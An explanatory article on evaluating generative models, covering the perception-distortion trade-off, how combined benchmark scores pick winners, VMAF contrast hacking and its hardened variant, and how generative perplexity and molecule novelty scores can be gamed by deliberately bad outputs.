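- A program that picks +1 or −1 at random is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. Its average squared error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. Its guesses match the real distribution exactly, so an observer can do no better than chance.
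- A program that always guesses +1 also has an average squared error of 2. Each guess could be real, but the set contains no −1, so it does not match the real distribution.

A program can also compromise by guessing 0 half the time and picking at random otherwise. Its squared error is then 1.5. The best possible observer, shown real values and guesses equally often, correctly identifies each as real or guessed 75% of the time. No program with the same error can fool that observer more often.

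Blau and Michaeli describe the general case with a function P(D), the smallest achievable difference between the distributions of restored and real images when the average distortion may not exceed D:

$$P(D)=\min\; d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D$$

Here X is the original image, X̂ is the restored image, Δ measures the distortion of one image, and d measures the difference between two distributions. By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D increases. For most common choices of d it is also convex, so the curve is steepest where distortion is lowest. There, a small further cut in distortion can greatly reduce realism.

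P(D) never rises as D increases, because a looser limit on distortion still permits every program that met the stricter one. The conflict comes from a related result, that minimising distortion does not reliably reproduce the real distribution when the input does not determine the original, whichever distortion measure is used.

For example, counting wrong guesses instead of squaring errors removes the conflict only when +1 and −1 are equally likely. Every guess is then wrong half the time, so picking at random doesn't raise the error rate. But if the truth is +1 in 60% of cases, always guessing +1 is wrong 40% of the time, while random guesses in the right proportions are wrong 48% of the time.

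For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also proved a limit on the cost of realism. If D_min is the lowest possible average error and D_max is the lowest possible error with perfect realism, then

$$D_{\max}\le 2D_{\min}$$

A given input could have come from any of several originals. The guess with the lowest expected squared error is their average, and that error equals their variance, V. A program can instead draw one of these originals at random, according to how likely each is. The true original and the draw vary independently around the average, each with variance V, so the expected squared difference between them is 2V. Over many inputs, the draws have the same distribution as real images.

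Doubling the squared error lowers PSNR by 3 dB. The program in the opening example lost 2 dB, which means its squared error rose by about 58%, so realism could account for the whole loss. But a realistic program with more than twice the squared error of the best known program has lost more fidelity than realism requires.

A loss below 3 dB may still be unnecessary, because the trade-off often requires a smaller loss than that limit. Suppose the original is a normally distributed number with variance 1, and the input is that number plus independent noise with the same distribution. The best guess halves the input and has a mean squared error of 0.50. Multiplying the input by 0.71 instead gives guesses with the same distribution as the original, and the error rises only to 0.59.

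The loss of accuracy also depends on what counts as realistic. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (Chen and Khisti, 2026) reviews the corresponding results for compression. For a normally distributed signal with variance 1, stored at one bit per value, the lowest possible squared error is 0.25. By the paper's formulas, making each decoded value realistic on its own raises the error to about 0.27. Making long sequences of values realistic as a whole raises it to 0.50 if the encoder and decoder share no random numbers.

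Real programs seem to face a similar conflict. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold, using six distortion measures and NIQE, a quality score that needs no reference image. None combined very low distortion with very good quality. Among the programs that came closest, those with less distortion had worse quality. The most realistic programs had nearly √2 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate ones, or almost twice the squared error.

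The theorem covers only the conflict between closeness to a reference and realism. It does not imply that legible lettering must lower picture quality or that a consistent 3D scene must look washed out, so a developer who calls such a loss unavoidable needs a separate argument.

### When the gain is real

Stein and colleagues tested two versions of DiT, one with weaker and one with stronger guidance, which here pushes each image towards its category. Stronger guidance raised the human error rate on ImageNet from 28.6% to 33.0%, a difference of about two standard errors. It also cut the effective number of distinct images per category from 14.2 to 5.6, measured by the Vendi score with DINOv2 features. The Fréchet distance computed with the same encoder worsened from 79 to 99.

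The guided version's images were probably more realistic, and the worse distance reflected a real loss of variety. Someone who needs one convincing picture may prefer strong guidance, while someone generating training data may not. Neither choice is metric gaming, as long as the developer reports both results.

Developers can also defend a poor standard score by saying that their images look better. *Image Generation with a Sphere Encoder* (2026) chose the versions with the best visual quality rather than the lowest FID. Extra sampling steps improved its ImageNet FID to 3.9 and sharpened edges, but could make objects more abstract. The paper also acknowledges that its images have slightly blurred edges, so part of its FID disadvantage may reflect a visible fault. Blind comparisons by outside raters would be stronger evidence than the developers' own judgement.

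Another defence is to validate the custom score itself. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) introduces a score based on wavelets, which separate coarse structure from fine detail, and tests it on an existing collection with about 1.13 million human judgements of distorted images. Across 116 types of distortion, its correlation with human opinion was 0.71, against 0.70 for a variant of FID. The score detects faults that people dislike. This is weaker evidence that WaiT's own images improved, since the test used images with blur, noise and other distortions rather than images WaiT generated.

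### How to tell the cases apart

If the loss is larger than noise, an evaluator can next check metrics that work differently. Agreement among similar metrics is much weaker evidence, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*. They scored synthetic retinal images with seven feature-based metrics using four encoders, including one trained on retinal images, and the metrics mostly ranked the generators alike.

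Wu and colleagues then added the images to the training data of programs that detect glaucoma. Across ten versions of StyleGAN3, better scores on each of the seven metrics tended to go with worse detectors. In about 38 of the 45 pairs, the version with the better FID produced the worse detector. The images may still have become more realistic, since the experiment measured only their usefulness for training. But agreement among the seven metrics was little better evidence of that usefulness than a single metric would have been.

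For the enlarged photographs, adding SSIM to PSNR would help little, because both compare the result with the original and tend to worsen when a program invents detail. Blau and Michaeli recommend pairing a metric that uses the original with one that does not.

Human raters can then judge the gain and the loss separately. They should not know which method made which image. Evaluators could ask them which texture looks more natural and, in a separate question with the original on display, which version is more accurate. A single question about overall preference would not show whether the texture had improved while accuracy fell.

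Finally, evaluators can check whether another method makes the same gain with a smaller loss. One method Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on any. In He and colleagues' experiments with a text reader, for example, GARDO matched the text accuracy of a simpler training method and did better on both preference scores and on variety. Reaching that accuracy therefore did not require the loss of quality.

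Failing to find a method that beats the others on both scores is weaker evidence of a real trade-off, because such a method may appear later. This happened in a 2018 contest, where some programs did better on both accuracy and quality than earlier programs that produced realistic images, according to Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018) in *2018 PIRM Challenge on Perceptual Image Super-resolution*.

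| Unrelated metrics | Human raters | Another method with the same gain and a smaller loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold steady or improve | See a gain and no loss | Not needed | The standard metric is misleading |
| Some get worse | See a gain and a loss | None known | A real trade-off, possibly forced by the task |
| Some get worse | See a gain and a loss | Exists | A real gain with an avoidable loss |
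| Most get worse | See a loss and no gain | Not needed | Metric gaming |

Raters can judge only properties they can see. Evaluators would need a physical test instead to check, for example, an improvement in how a simulated object's mass or friction is modelled.

The fixed noise pattern that lowered FID fits the last row because it made the images visibly worse. The generators trained on a text reader are harder to classify because their text score reflected a real gain in legibility. That score is evidence of better lettering, but presenting it as evidence of better images overall would be misleading.

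## Reporting a custom score together with established ones

When a benchmark reports a text-accuracy score beside an image-quality score, readers can see whether a generator's lettering improved while its pictures got worse. Many readers also want to know which generator is best, and the answer can depend on how the benchmark combines the two scores.

### How the rule decides the winner

Suppose a benchmark compares three methods that each turn one photograph of an object into views from other angles. It gives each method a custom score for 3D consistency. It also reports image quality, so that readers can see any loss of quality that accompanies a gain in the custom score. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

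| Method | 3D consistency | Image quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 50 | 74 |
| B | 78 | 66 | 72 |
| C | 60 | 80 | 70 |

Method A specialises in consistency. Whether it wins depends on the rule:

- With separate columns, A leads on consistency and C on image quality, and there is no overall winner.
- With an equally weighted average, A wins.
- If the benchmark requires an image quality of at least 60 and ranks by consistency, B wins because A does not qualify.
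- If the benchmark requires a consistency of at least 55 and ranks by image quality, C wins.
- Under Pareto dominance, all three methods survive, because none is at least as good as another on both measures.

The average is the easiest combined score to raise by specialising in one metric. A scores 16 points lower than B on image quality but 20 points higher on consistency, so its average is 2 points higher. With equal weights, the average rises whenever consistency rises by more than quality falls. Setting a minimum score for image quality prevents this, because extra consistency cannot make up for falling below it.

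Pareto dominance cannot eliminate the specialist, though it does not make it the winner. No other method can dominate the one with the highest consistency score, even if that method produces only blank images. With separate columns, A's developers can truthfully advertise first place for consistency, which misleads only if they leave out the other column.

Averages are also sensitive to units. If one metric is in decibels and the other is a percentage, the benchmark has to rescale them before averaging. One way is to set the lowest value in each column to 0 and the highest to 1. In the example, A and C then average 0.500 and B wins with 0.504. But if a fourth method scores 20 for consistency and 45 for image quality, worse than the others on both, the averages for A, B and C become 0.57, 0.67 and 0.76, and the winner changes from B to C. Dividing by a fixed reference value avoids this, as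 the six-encoder average does with real photographs.

Adding up each method's ranks across metrics avoids mixing units but discards the size of every difference. Fingscheidt, Karabutov and colleagues (2026) used rank totals in *On Optimizing Image Codecs for VMAF NEG* to compare versions of three neural image codecs, which compress pictures and restore them. They fine-tuned the decoder, the part that restores the picture, on eight mixtures of three metrics, including VMAF NEG, a video-quality score discussed below, and multi-scale SSIM, which computes SSIM at several resolutions.

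| Metric used to tune the decoder | PSNR for the three codecs (dB) | Rank total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| VMAF NEG alone | 13.9, 20.9, 13.6 | 38 |
| Multi-scale SSIM alone | 31.5, 31.5, 35.1 | 40 |

The version with ruined PSNR has the better total because of how ties were ranked. Versions with equal scores shared a place, and the next version took the place immediately after, so for one codec a multi-scale SSIM of 0.538 counted as only one place worse than 0.969. If the ranking had left gaps after ties, as sports rankings usually do, the totals would have been 51 and 40. The tie rule did not affect the recommended decoder, a mixture with a total of 25.

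### The PIRM 2018 contest

The 2018 PIRM super-resolution contest used a threshold rule. Twenty-one teams wrote programs to enlarge photographs fourfold and ran them on 100 test images without access to the originals. Blau and colleagues divided the entries into three regions by root-mean-square error (RMSE), with upper limits of 11.5, 12.5 and 16 grey levels. These limits correspond to a PSNR of about 26.9, 26.2 and 24.0 dB. Teams could enter all three regions.

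Within each region, the entry with the lowest perceptual index won. This index combines two quality scores that do not use the original image:

$$\mathrm{PI}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big((10-\mathrm{Ma})+\mathrm{NIQE}\big)$$

Ma is a learned score where higher is better, so the formula subtracts it from 10. Lower is better for NIQE. An image with a Ma score of 8 and a NIQE of 4 has an index of 3.

Neither measure would have worked alone. Blau and colleagues point out that a program could achieve perfect perceptual quality by ignoring its input and returning random natural photographs, but the RMSE limit excludes such a program. Ranking by RMSE alone would have favoured programs like EDSR, which was built for accuracy and produced blurry images that raters mostly called "definitely fake".

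| RMSE limit | Winning team | RMSE | Perceptual index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 | IPCV | 11.48 | 2.709 |
| 12.5 | TTI | 12.40 | 2.199 |
| 16 | SuperSR | 15.30 | 1.978 |

Teams got no credit for beating the error threshold, so they used nearly all the permitted error. Under the strictest limit, eight of the top nine entries had an RMSE between 11.37 and 11.50. This helped the comparison because the index was ranking programs with almost equal accuracy.

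The drawback appears in the widest region, where TTI came fifth with an index of 2.040, only 0.06 worse than the winner's, although its squared error was 26% lower. When two indexes differed by no more than 0.01, the organisers treated them as tied and ranked the entry with the lower RMSE higher. Under this rule, BOE (index 2.019, RMSE 14.24) took second place ahead of IPCV (index 2.013, RMSE 15.26).

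With three limits, the organisers also did not have to choose one correct balance between accuracy and realism. A single strict limit would have excluded programs for a loss of accuracy that, according to the trade-off theorem, realism can require. Under the strictest limit, a small loss of accuracy allowed a large improvement in the index, with the winner scoring 45% better than EDSR while its RMSE was only 7% higher.

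To check the index, 35 people rated 20 images from each of 12 programs, on a scale from 1 for "definitely fake" to 4 for "definitely real". They did not see the originals, so they were judging realism and not accuracy. For the top ten entries, the rank correlation between the index and the ratings had a magnitude of 0.83. But the index was much better at distinguishing programs from different regions than at ordering programs within one. The RMSE limits already separated the regions, so the contest used the index to rank programs within each region, where it was least reliable. The winner of a region may not have been the program people would have chosen.

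RMSE and SSIM were anticorrelated with the ratings, because the more accurate entries looked less real. RMSE was still useful as a limit to keep the enlarged image close to the original.

### Could bland views win on MVGBench?

RMSE needs an original image, which does not exist for the unseen side of an object. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *MVGBench*, therefore measure whether a generator's views agree with each other. The generator receives one picture of an object and produces 16 to 21 views around it. Scoring has three steps:

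1. A program divides the views into two sets, which overlap slightly if there are few views.
2. It builds a 3D model from each set by Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as many soft, coloured blobs.
3. It computes the Chamfer distance between the two models, then renders both from the same 16 viewpoints and compares the renders by depth, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS.

If the views are consistent, the two models should be nearly identical. True views of a 3D object score about 30 to 31 dB on the PSNR comparison because the models never fit the images exactly.

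The procedure does not check what the views show, so a set of pure white images would be perfectly consistent, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. They also passed true views of 30 objects through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and restores images, losing fine detail. This slight smoothing improved the depth error from 9.82 to 9.05 but worsened the other four consistency measures, with the PSNR comparison falling from 31.9 to 30.3 dB.

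The benchmark adds five companion metrics. The image-quality score is the share of images that a vision-language model classifies as good overall. Three more metrics use the same model to check whether the image shows the right kind of object, the right colours and the right style. The fifth metric, oFID, is a Fréchet distance computed on CLIP features for each object separately and then averaged. It matched people's choice between two generators 77% of the time, compared with 50% for ordinary FID, which is no better than chance.

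The table shows results for 202 scanned objects. ViFiGen is the generator that Xie and colleagues built themselves, starting from SV3D.

| Generator | Consistency (PSNR, dB) | Good image | Right object | Right colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViFiGen | 29.1 | 54% | 77% | 85% |
| SyncDreamer | 27.2 | 24% | 64% | 85% |
| SV3D | 26.0 | 50% | 69% | 85% |
| Hi3D | 25.3 | 55% | 74% | 87% |
| Vivid123 | 17.8 | 50% | 56% | 74% |

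A ranking by consistency alone would have put SyncDreamer first among the 12 existing generators in the benchmark, but its images passed the quality question less than half as often as SV3D's. On photographs of real objects, SyncDreamer again led the existing generators on consistency, but only 12% of its images passed, the lowest share of all.

The questions about content reveal a different fault. Vivid123's images passed the quality question almost as often as Hi3D's, but they showed the right kind of object only 56% of the time, the lowest rate of any generator. SyncDreamer did as well as SV3D on the colour question, so that question would not have revealed its faults.

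MVGBench reports separate columns and names no overall winner. The separate columns help in judging ViFiGen, because its developers also designed the consistency score on which it leads. ViFiGen's images passed the quality question slightly more often than SV3D's, so its extra consistency probably did not come from blander images.

The image-quality score is coarse because a yes-or-no answer cannot distinguish a slightly soft image from a sharp one. When people answered the same questions for 400 images, their average scores for five generators closely tracked the model's. That supports using the model to compare generators, but not necessarily to detect a small loss in quality.

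### A companion that barely moved

Companies that stream video often compare codecs with VMAF, a score from Netflix that runs from 0 to 100. It combines measures of preserved information, lost detail and motion, using a formula fitted to viewers' ratings.

In *Hacking VMAF with Video Color and Contrast Distortion*, Zvezdakova, Zvezdakov and colleagues (2019) searched for simple colour and contrast adjustments that would raise VMAF without lowering SSIM. On one clip, spreading out the range of brightness raised VMAF from 68 to 74, while SSIM fell from 0.88 to 0.86. The effect varied among the four clips they tested, and sharpening did not raise VMAF on one of them.

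In the published examples, the adjusted frames look nearly the same as the unadjusted ones. The small change in SSIM was therefore roughly accurate, while the gain in VMAF mostly didn't reflect a visible improvement. Someone who saw only these two scores would probably conclude that the video had improved with almost nothing lost. Companion metrics can show what was lost in achieving a gain, but a stable companion score is not evidence that the gain was real.

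Stronger adjustments visibly damage the picture. Siniukov, Antsiferova and colleagues (2021), in *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, tuned several common filters on 618 videos. The most effective was CLAHE, which increases contrast separately in small areas of the frame. It raised VMAF by a median of 50.2% and by as much as 218.8%. Netflix's software normally caps scores at 100, so increases this large appear in full only when the cap is removed. When VMAF rose by more than 50 points, the picture usually got worse.

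Siniukov and colleagues also asked 114 people to compare original and filtered versions of six videos. The filters had raised VMAF by an average of 46%, but viewers chose the original in 58.3% of direct comparisons. Versions made with one kind of filter, which compresses the range of brightness, were more popular than the original. The researchers concluded that evaluators should not rely on viewers' preferences alone either, because people may choose the more attractive picture over the more faithful one.

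### How VMAF NEG works

Netflix introduced VMAF NEG ("no enhancement gain"), a hardened version of VMAF, in 2020. Li (2020), in *On VMAF's property in the presence of image enhancement operations*, explains that VMAF rewards contrast because two of its components can score higher than they would for a perfect copy.

One of them, visual information fidelity (VIF), treats each small patch of the processed frame as the original patch multiplied by a gain, g, plus noise. Compression usually makes g less than 1, while sharpening or added contrast can make it greater than 1. If the processing adds no noise, the value for one patch is

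$$\mathrm{VIF}=\frac{\log_2(1+g^2 r)}{\log_2(1+r)}$$

where r is the strength of the original detail relative to the noise in human vision. Suppose r is 15. A perfect copy has g = 1 and a VIF of 1. Increasing the contrast by 20% makes g equal to 1.2, and VIF rises to log₂(22.6)/log₂(16), or about 1.12. VMAF NEG replaces any g above 1 with 1, so the extra contrast earns nothing. It limits the other component, which measures lost detail, in a similar way.

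The same change in contrast hardly affects SSIM. If a patch's contrast is multiplied by k and its average brightness stays the same, SSIM is approximately 2k/(1 + k²). For k = 1.2 this is 0.984, a loss of less than 2%. The formula is almost flat near k = 1, which helps explain how VMAF could rise while SSIM barely changed. PSNR is more sensitive. In an example from Li, a contrast-stretched frame had an SSIM of 0.987 but a PSNR of only 24.4 dB.

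Li compared the two versions of VMAF on a single frame, without capping scores at 100. The last two rows come from libaom, an AV1 video encoder with an optional mode that tunes its output for VMAF.

| Frame | VMAF | VMAF NEG |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4 | 97.4 |
| Sharpened | 112.0 | 85.3 |
| Brightness range spread out | 144.0 | 78.7 |
| Compressed normally | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| Compressed in VMAF-tuning mode | 104.8 | 87.7 |

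Under VMAF, the tuned encoder appears better than the normal one by almost 10 points. Under VMAF NEG it is worse by almost 6.

The hardening may have reduced accuracy. Li found that VMAF NEG predicted viewers' ratings as well as VMAF did on two collections of compressed video, and that its scores were typically 1 to 3 points lower. But *Objective video quality metrics application to video codecs comparisons* (2021), which used ratings from several hundred viewers, found that VMAF NEG correlated less strongly with those ratings than VMAF did.

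VMAF NEG can still be exploited. Siniukov and colleagues raised it by up to 23.6%, and by 5.93% on average, by sharpening videos and adjusting their brightness curve before compression. This may work because the cap applies only when g exceeds 1. If compression would lower g to 0.8, sharpening beforehand can bring it back towards 1 without reaching the cap. In the viewing test, the same combination of filters gave the worst visual quality, though possibly with different settings.

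Training directly on the metric did much more damage. Fingscheidt and colleagues fine-tuned one codec's decoder on VMAF NEG alone, which raised the score from 79.8 to 85.1, but PSNR fell from 31.6 to 13.9 dB and horizontal lines covered the restored pictures. Tuning only the encoder did less harm, giving a VMAF NEG of 82.8 and a PSNR of 29.2 dB, perhaps because the unchanged decoder could still produce only fairly normal images.

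Judging from the formulas, PSNR may have fallen so far partly because adding the same amount to every pixel changes neither VIF nor the other component. VIF depends on variances and covariances, and the other component depends on differences between neighbouring pixels. A uniform shift of 51 grey levels would by itself reduce PSNR to 14.0 dB. Including a small share of other metrics in the training loss prevented the collapse. With weights of 80% on VMAF NEG and 10% each on squared error and multi-scale SSIM, VMAF NEG still rose to 81.8, and PSNR fell only to 31.1 dB.

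Netflix released VMAF v1 in June 2026. According to Fora Soft, a video-software company that quotes Netflix's announcement, v1 applies the NEG limit by default and needs no separate model. Much software still uses the earlier generation, v0, for which users must select NEG themselves, and Netflix's *VMAF* documentation still covers the v0 models. A codec comparison should therefore state which version it used.

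*VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) also adds a component that measures distracting additions such as blockiness, because the component for lost detail could be insensitive to them. Fingscheidt and colleagues used the older version in their experiments, so their results do not show whether v1 would resist the same training.

### Choosing a companion metric

A companion metric is useful if it gets worse under changes that lower quality and that the custom score does not penalise. In terms of gradients, let v be a small change to the output, S the custom score, Q the quality and C the companion, with higher values better for all three. The dangerous changes are those with

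$$\nabla S\cdot v\ge 0\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla Q\cdot v<0$$

and the companion reveals such a change only if ∇C · v is also negative.

In the earlier video generator example, the score rose with both true consistency and blur. Adding a second consistency score that also rises with blur would make every false gain look real. A sharpness score would fall as soon as training began to raise the first score by adding blur, even though sharpness doesn't measure consistency. Neither addition would detect a colour cast, which needs a separate measure. Similarly, evaluators of text can report entropy alongside perplexity, because repetitive text can have a very low perplexity.

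A metric reported alongside a custom score can be useful even if it is not a good measure of overall quality. In *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022) trained small networks to alter images before JPEG compression so that one chosen metric would improve. They did this for LPIPS and three other metrics that compare an image with its original, then asked 531 people to choose between compressed images with and without the alteration.

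| Metric the network was trained to improve | Metric favoured the altered image | People favoured the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| VIF | 76.3% | 1.3% |
| DISTS | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| HaarPSI | 57.5% | 17.9% |

PSNR and SSIM revealed the alterations best, although the researchers consider both too weakly correlated with human opinion to measure visual quality. DISTS failed to reveal images altered to improve LPIPS. The researchers suggest this is because the two metrics are too similar in structure, since both compare features from a neural network.

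The best established score to report depends on the custom score. SSIM detected these alterations but missed most of the contrast changes that raised VMAF. PSNR is sensitive to contrast, but blur can raise it, so it would be a poor check on a consistency score that blur can also raise. MVGBench's question about image quality is better suited to that score.

Publishing established scores alongside a custom one gives developers more scores to optimise. The 2022 paper suggests that someone could train a network to raise all the image-quality metrics at once, which would leave no sign of the alteration in any of them.

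## Testing a benchmark with deliberately bad outputs

Evaluators can look for weaknesses in a set of metrics before anyone trains on them. They make plainly bad outputs, compute every score in the benchmark and check whether those outputs would pass as good. A simple example is a set of blank white images, which would be perfectly consistent under MVGBench. Similar tests on text, molecules and 3D scenes have exposed less obvious failures.

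### What generative perplexity measures

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most predict one token at a time, so the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Diffusion language models instead start from a masked or scrambled text and refine many positions at once. Computing the probability of a text would mean adding up the probabilities of every series of refinements that could produce it, which is impractical.

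Researchers therefore usually evaluate these models by generative perplexity. The model writes some texts, and a fixed second model, usually GPT-2 Large, measures how predictable they are. For a generator G, a scorer R and texts x of L tokens each:

$$\mathrm{GenPPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)]\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 20 means the text was as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 20 equally likely tokens.

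Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain how a bad generator can score well. Adding and subtracting ln G(x) inside the average splits it into two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln R(x)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[-\ln G(x)]}_{H(G)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\left[\ln\frac{G(x)}{R(x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(G\,\Vert\,R)}$$

H(G) is the generator's entropy, which measures how varied its texts are and is zero if it always produces the same one. The other term is the KL divergence between the generator and the scorer. A generator can lower its perplexity by becoming more like the scorer or by producing less varied texts. Ordinary perplexity does not have this problem because it uses a fixed set of human-written texts, whose entropy is the same for every model.

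A generator with no variety can get the best possible score. If x* is the text to which the scorer assigns the highest probability, then −ln R(x) is never smaller than −ln R(x*), so its average over a generator's outputs cannot be smaller either. A generator that always writes x* reaches that minimum.

Suppose only three texts exist, each one token long, and the scorer assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A generator with exactly these probabilities has an entropy of 1.04 and a divergence of 0, so its perplexity is e^1.04, or 2.83. A generator that always writes the most likely text has an entropy of 0 and a divergence of 0.69, so its perplexity is 2. The second generator gets the better score, since lower perplexity is better, although it matches the scorer less well.

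Small losses of variety can also lower perplexity. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, point out that if the divergence stays the same, reducing the entropy per token by δ multiplies the perplexity by e^−δ. A reduction of 0.3 therefore lowers perplexity by 26%. They reversed the ranking of three diffusion language models by slightly changing the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens.

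### Four text generators that need no training

Researchers usually report unigram entropy alongside perplexity to catch repetitive text. They compute −Σ p(w) ln p(w) for each text, where p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are w, and average the result over all texts. A text that repeats one token scores 0, while one that uses 400 different tokens equally often scores ln 400, or about 5.99.

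Franca and Tong tested this pair of metrics with four programs that use only counts of common tokens and phrases:

- Top-k picks every token independently from the k most common ones, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror-k writes half a text in the same way, then copies that half to make the rest.
- Periodic-k lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and repeats the list until the text is long enough. All its texts are identical.
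- Phrase bank-m joins random five-token phrases from the m most common ones.

The table compares the deliberately bad outputs with real text and the outputs of two trained diffusion models on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Each set contains 1,024 texts of up to 1,024 tokens. MAUVE compares a generated set with a real one by grouping texts with similar GPT-2 features and comparing how common each group is. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

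| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (trained) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| MDLM (trained) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror-5000 | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank-5000 | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-64 | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic-400 writes a meaningless list of common words and punctuation marks, yet it beats Plaid on both perplexity and entropy. Only one of the 12 trained generators in the comparison has a lower perplexity. This is probably because GPT-2 can easily predict the list once it starts to repeat, and the repeated part makes up 624 of the 1,024 tokens.

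An evaluator might notice that an entropy of 5.93 is unusually high, because Pynadath and colleagues found that most OpenWebText texts fall between 5.2 and 5.7. But Franca and Tong also tried lists of other lengths, and the ones with entropies from 5.18 to 5.64 had perplexities between 4.73 and 7.14, far better than that of real text. An evaluator using only these two metrics would have no reason to reject these lists unless the perplexity seemed too good.

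The other three programs are weaker evidence against the pair of metrics. Mirror-5000 has a lower perplexity than seven of the trained generators and an almost normal entropy. Phrase bank and Top-64 also beat MDLM on perplexity, but evaluators would detect them by their low entropy.

The weakness also matters outside deliberate tests, as a trained generator called CoBit-M shows. It had the lowest perplexity of the 12, at 19.3, but the worst average rank on six measures that compare generated texts with real ones. With more refinement steps, its perplexity fell, but its texts became more similar to each other and, as a set, less like real text.

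Perplexity is still informative about individual texts from ordinary generators. Among the 12 trained generators, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.90 with ratings by Nemotron, a large language model that compared texts in pairs. Nemotron's ratings agreed moderately with those of nine people, who read only the first 35 words of each text.

### Why unigram entropy misses the repetition

Evaluators compute unigram entropy separately for each text, so it doesn't detect whether a text repeats the previous one. Unigram entropy also ignores token order. Periodic-400 uses hundreds of different tokens in each text, which gives it the highest unigram entropy in the comparison, but its true entropy, H(G), is zero.

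Measuring H(G) directly isn't feasible. Nearly all of 1,024 long texts from an ordinary generator will be different, so a simple estimate would be about ln 1,024 whether the generator could write a few hundred thousand texts or many billions.

A set of outputs can be bad even when each text in it is well written. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose a passage from OpenWebText with low perplexity and above-average entropy, then copied it 512 times. A person who read only one copy would find nothing wrong with it. The copies had a lower perplexity than 512 different real texts (6.43 against 15.14) and a higher entropy (5.735 against 5.443).

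They also found that two kinds of damage can offset each other's effect on average entropy. They combined 205 repetitive texts, with an average entropy of 5.118, and 307 texts made from unrelated passages, with an average entropy of 5.650. The combined set had an almost normal average entropy of 5.437 and a perplexity 25.3% below that of real text.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, for texts of equal length, a generator needs at most three different texts to match any large collection on both metrics. Each text in the collection can be plotted as a point, with its log perplexity on one axis and its entropy on the other. The collection's average lies inside the outline of these points, so it also lies inside or on the edge of a triangle with three of the points as its corners. A generator can therefore reproduce the average by writing only those three texts in the right proportions. Scoring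 more texts would measure the two averages more precisely but would not reveal the lack of variety.

Any score that grades texts separately, including a rating by a person or a language model, has a similar weakness. A generator's average score cannot exceed the score of the highest-scoring text, so a generator that always repeats that text does at least as well as any other.

Measures that compare whole sets of texts can detect such repetition. MAUVE did so in experiments by Jiang and colleagues, but its response to other damage depended on the type of damage and the text features used. Comparing sets can miss rare failures. In the measure that Jiang and colleagues propose, the expected distance grows with the square of the share of bad texts. If 1% of the texts are nonsense and the rest match real text perfectly, the distance is at most 0.0002 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

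### A molecule generator that adds one carbon atom

Chemists use generative models to propose molecules that might become drugs. *GuacaMol* (2018), a widely used benchmark for these models, includes a simple test with bad outputs. A dummy generator returns random molecules from the training data as a baseline for other generators to beat. Its molecules look realistic because they are real, but it scores zero for novelty because they are all copies.

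*On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) describes a program called AddCarbon that games the novelty score. It takes a molecule from the training data, written as a string of characters, and inserts a C for carbon at a random position. If the result is a valid molecule that is not in the training data, AddCarbon returns it. For example, it can turn ethanol (CCO) into propanol (CCCO).

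The table gives the scores reported in *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation*, a summary of the paper. All five scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The score in the last row is based on a Fréchet distance computed with an encoder for molecules. LSTM and VAE are trained neural networks.

| Score | Dummy generator | AddCarbon | LSTM | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid molecules | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 | 0.870 |
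| No duplicates | 0.997 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Novelty | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.912 | 0.974 |
| Similar chemical properties | 0.998 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| Fréchet score | 0.929 | 0.871 | 0.913 | 0.863 |

Of the five trained generators in the full comparison, only LSTM had a better Fréchet score than AddCarbon. The novelty score checks for exact copies, so changing a single atom is enough to pass. The other scores barely change because the altered molecules are so similar to the originals.

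Renz and colleagues recommend measuring how much probability a generator assigns to real molecules that were not in its training data. AddCarbon would do badly on this test because it can produce only molecules one carbon away from the training data, so it would assign most of these a probability of zero. But the test works only for generators whose probabilities are practical to compute, which again excludes most diffusion models.

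### Corruptions with a known ranking

Evaluators can also damage good outputs by known amounts and check that the scores worsen as the damage increases, a requirement that *APEX* (2026), a proposed image metric, calls monotonicity. The pairs of clean and flawed images that exposed weaknesses in several reward models are a related test with only one level of damage.

*TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark for small objects in aerial images, damaged 100 real scenes by compression, blur, noise and the removal of objects, at three levels each. One of its scores measures whether a detector can find the objects, and the other compares their appearance with that of real ones. Both scores worsened at every step for all four kinds of damage, but removing objects barely changed the appearance score, so the benchmark reports the two separately.

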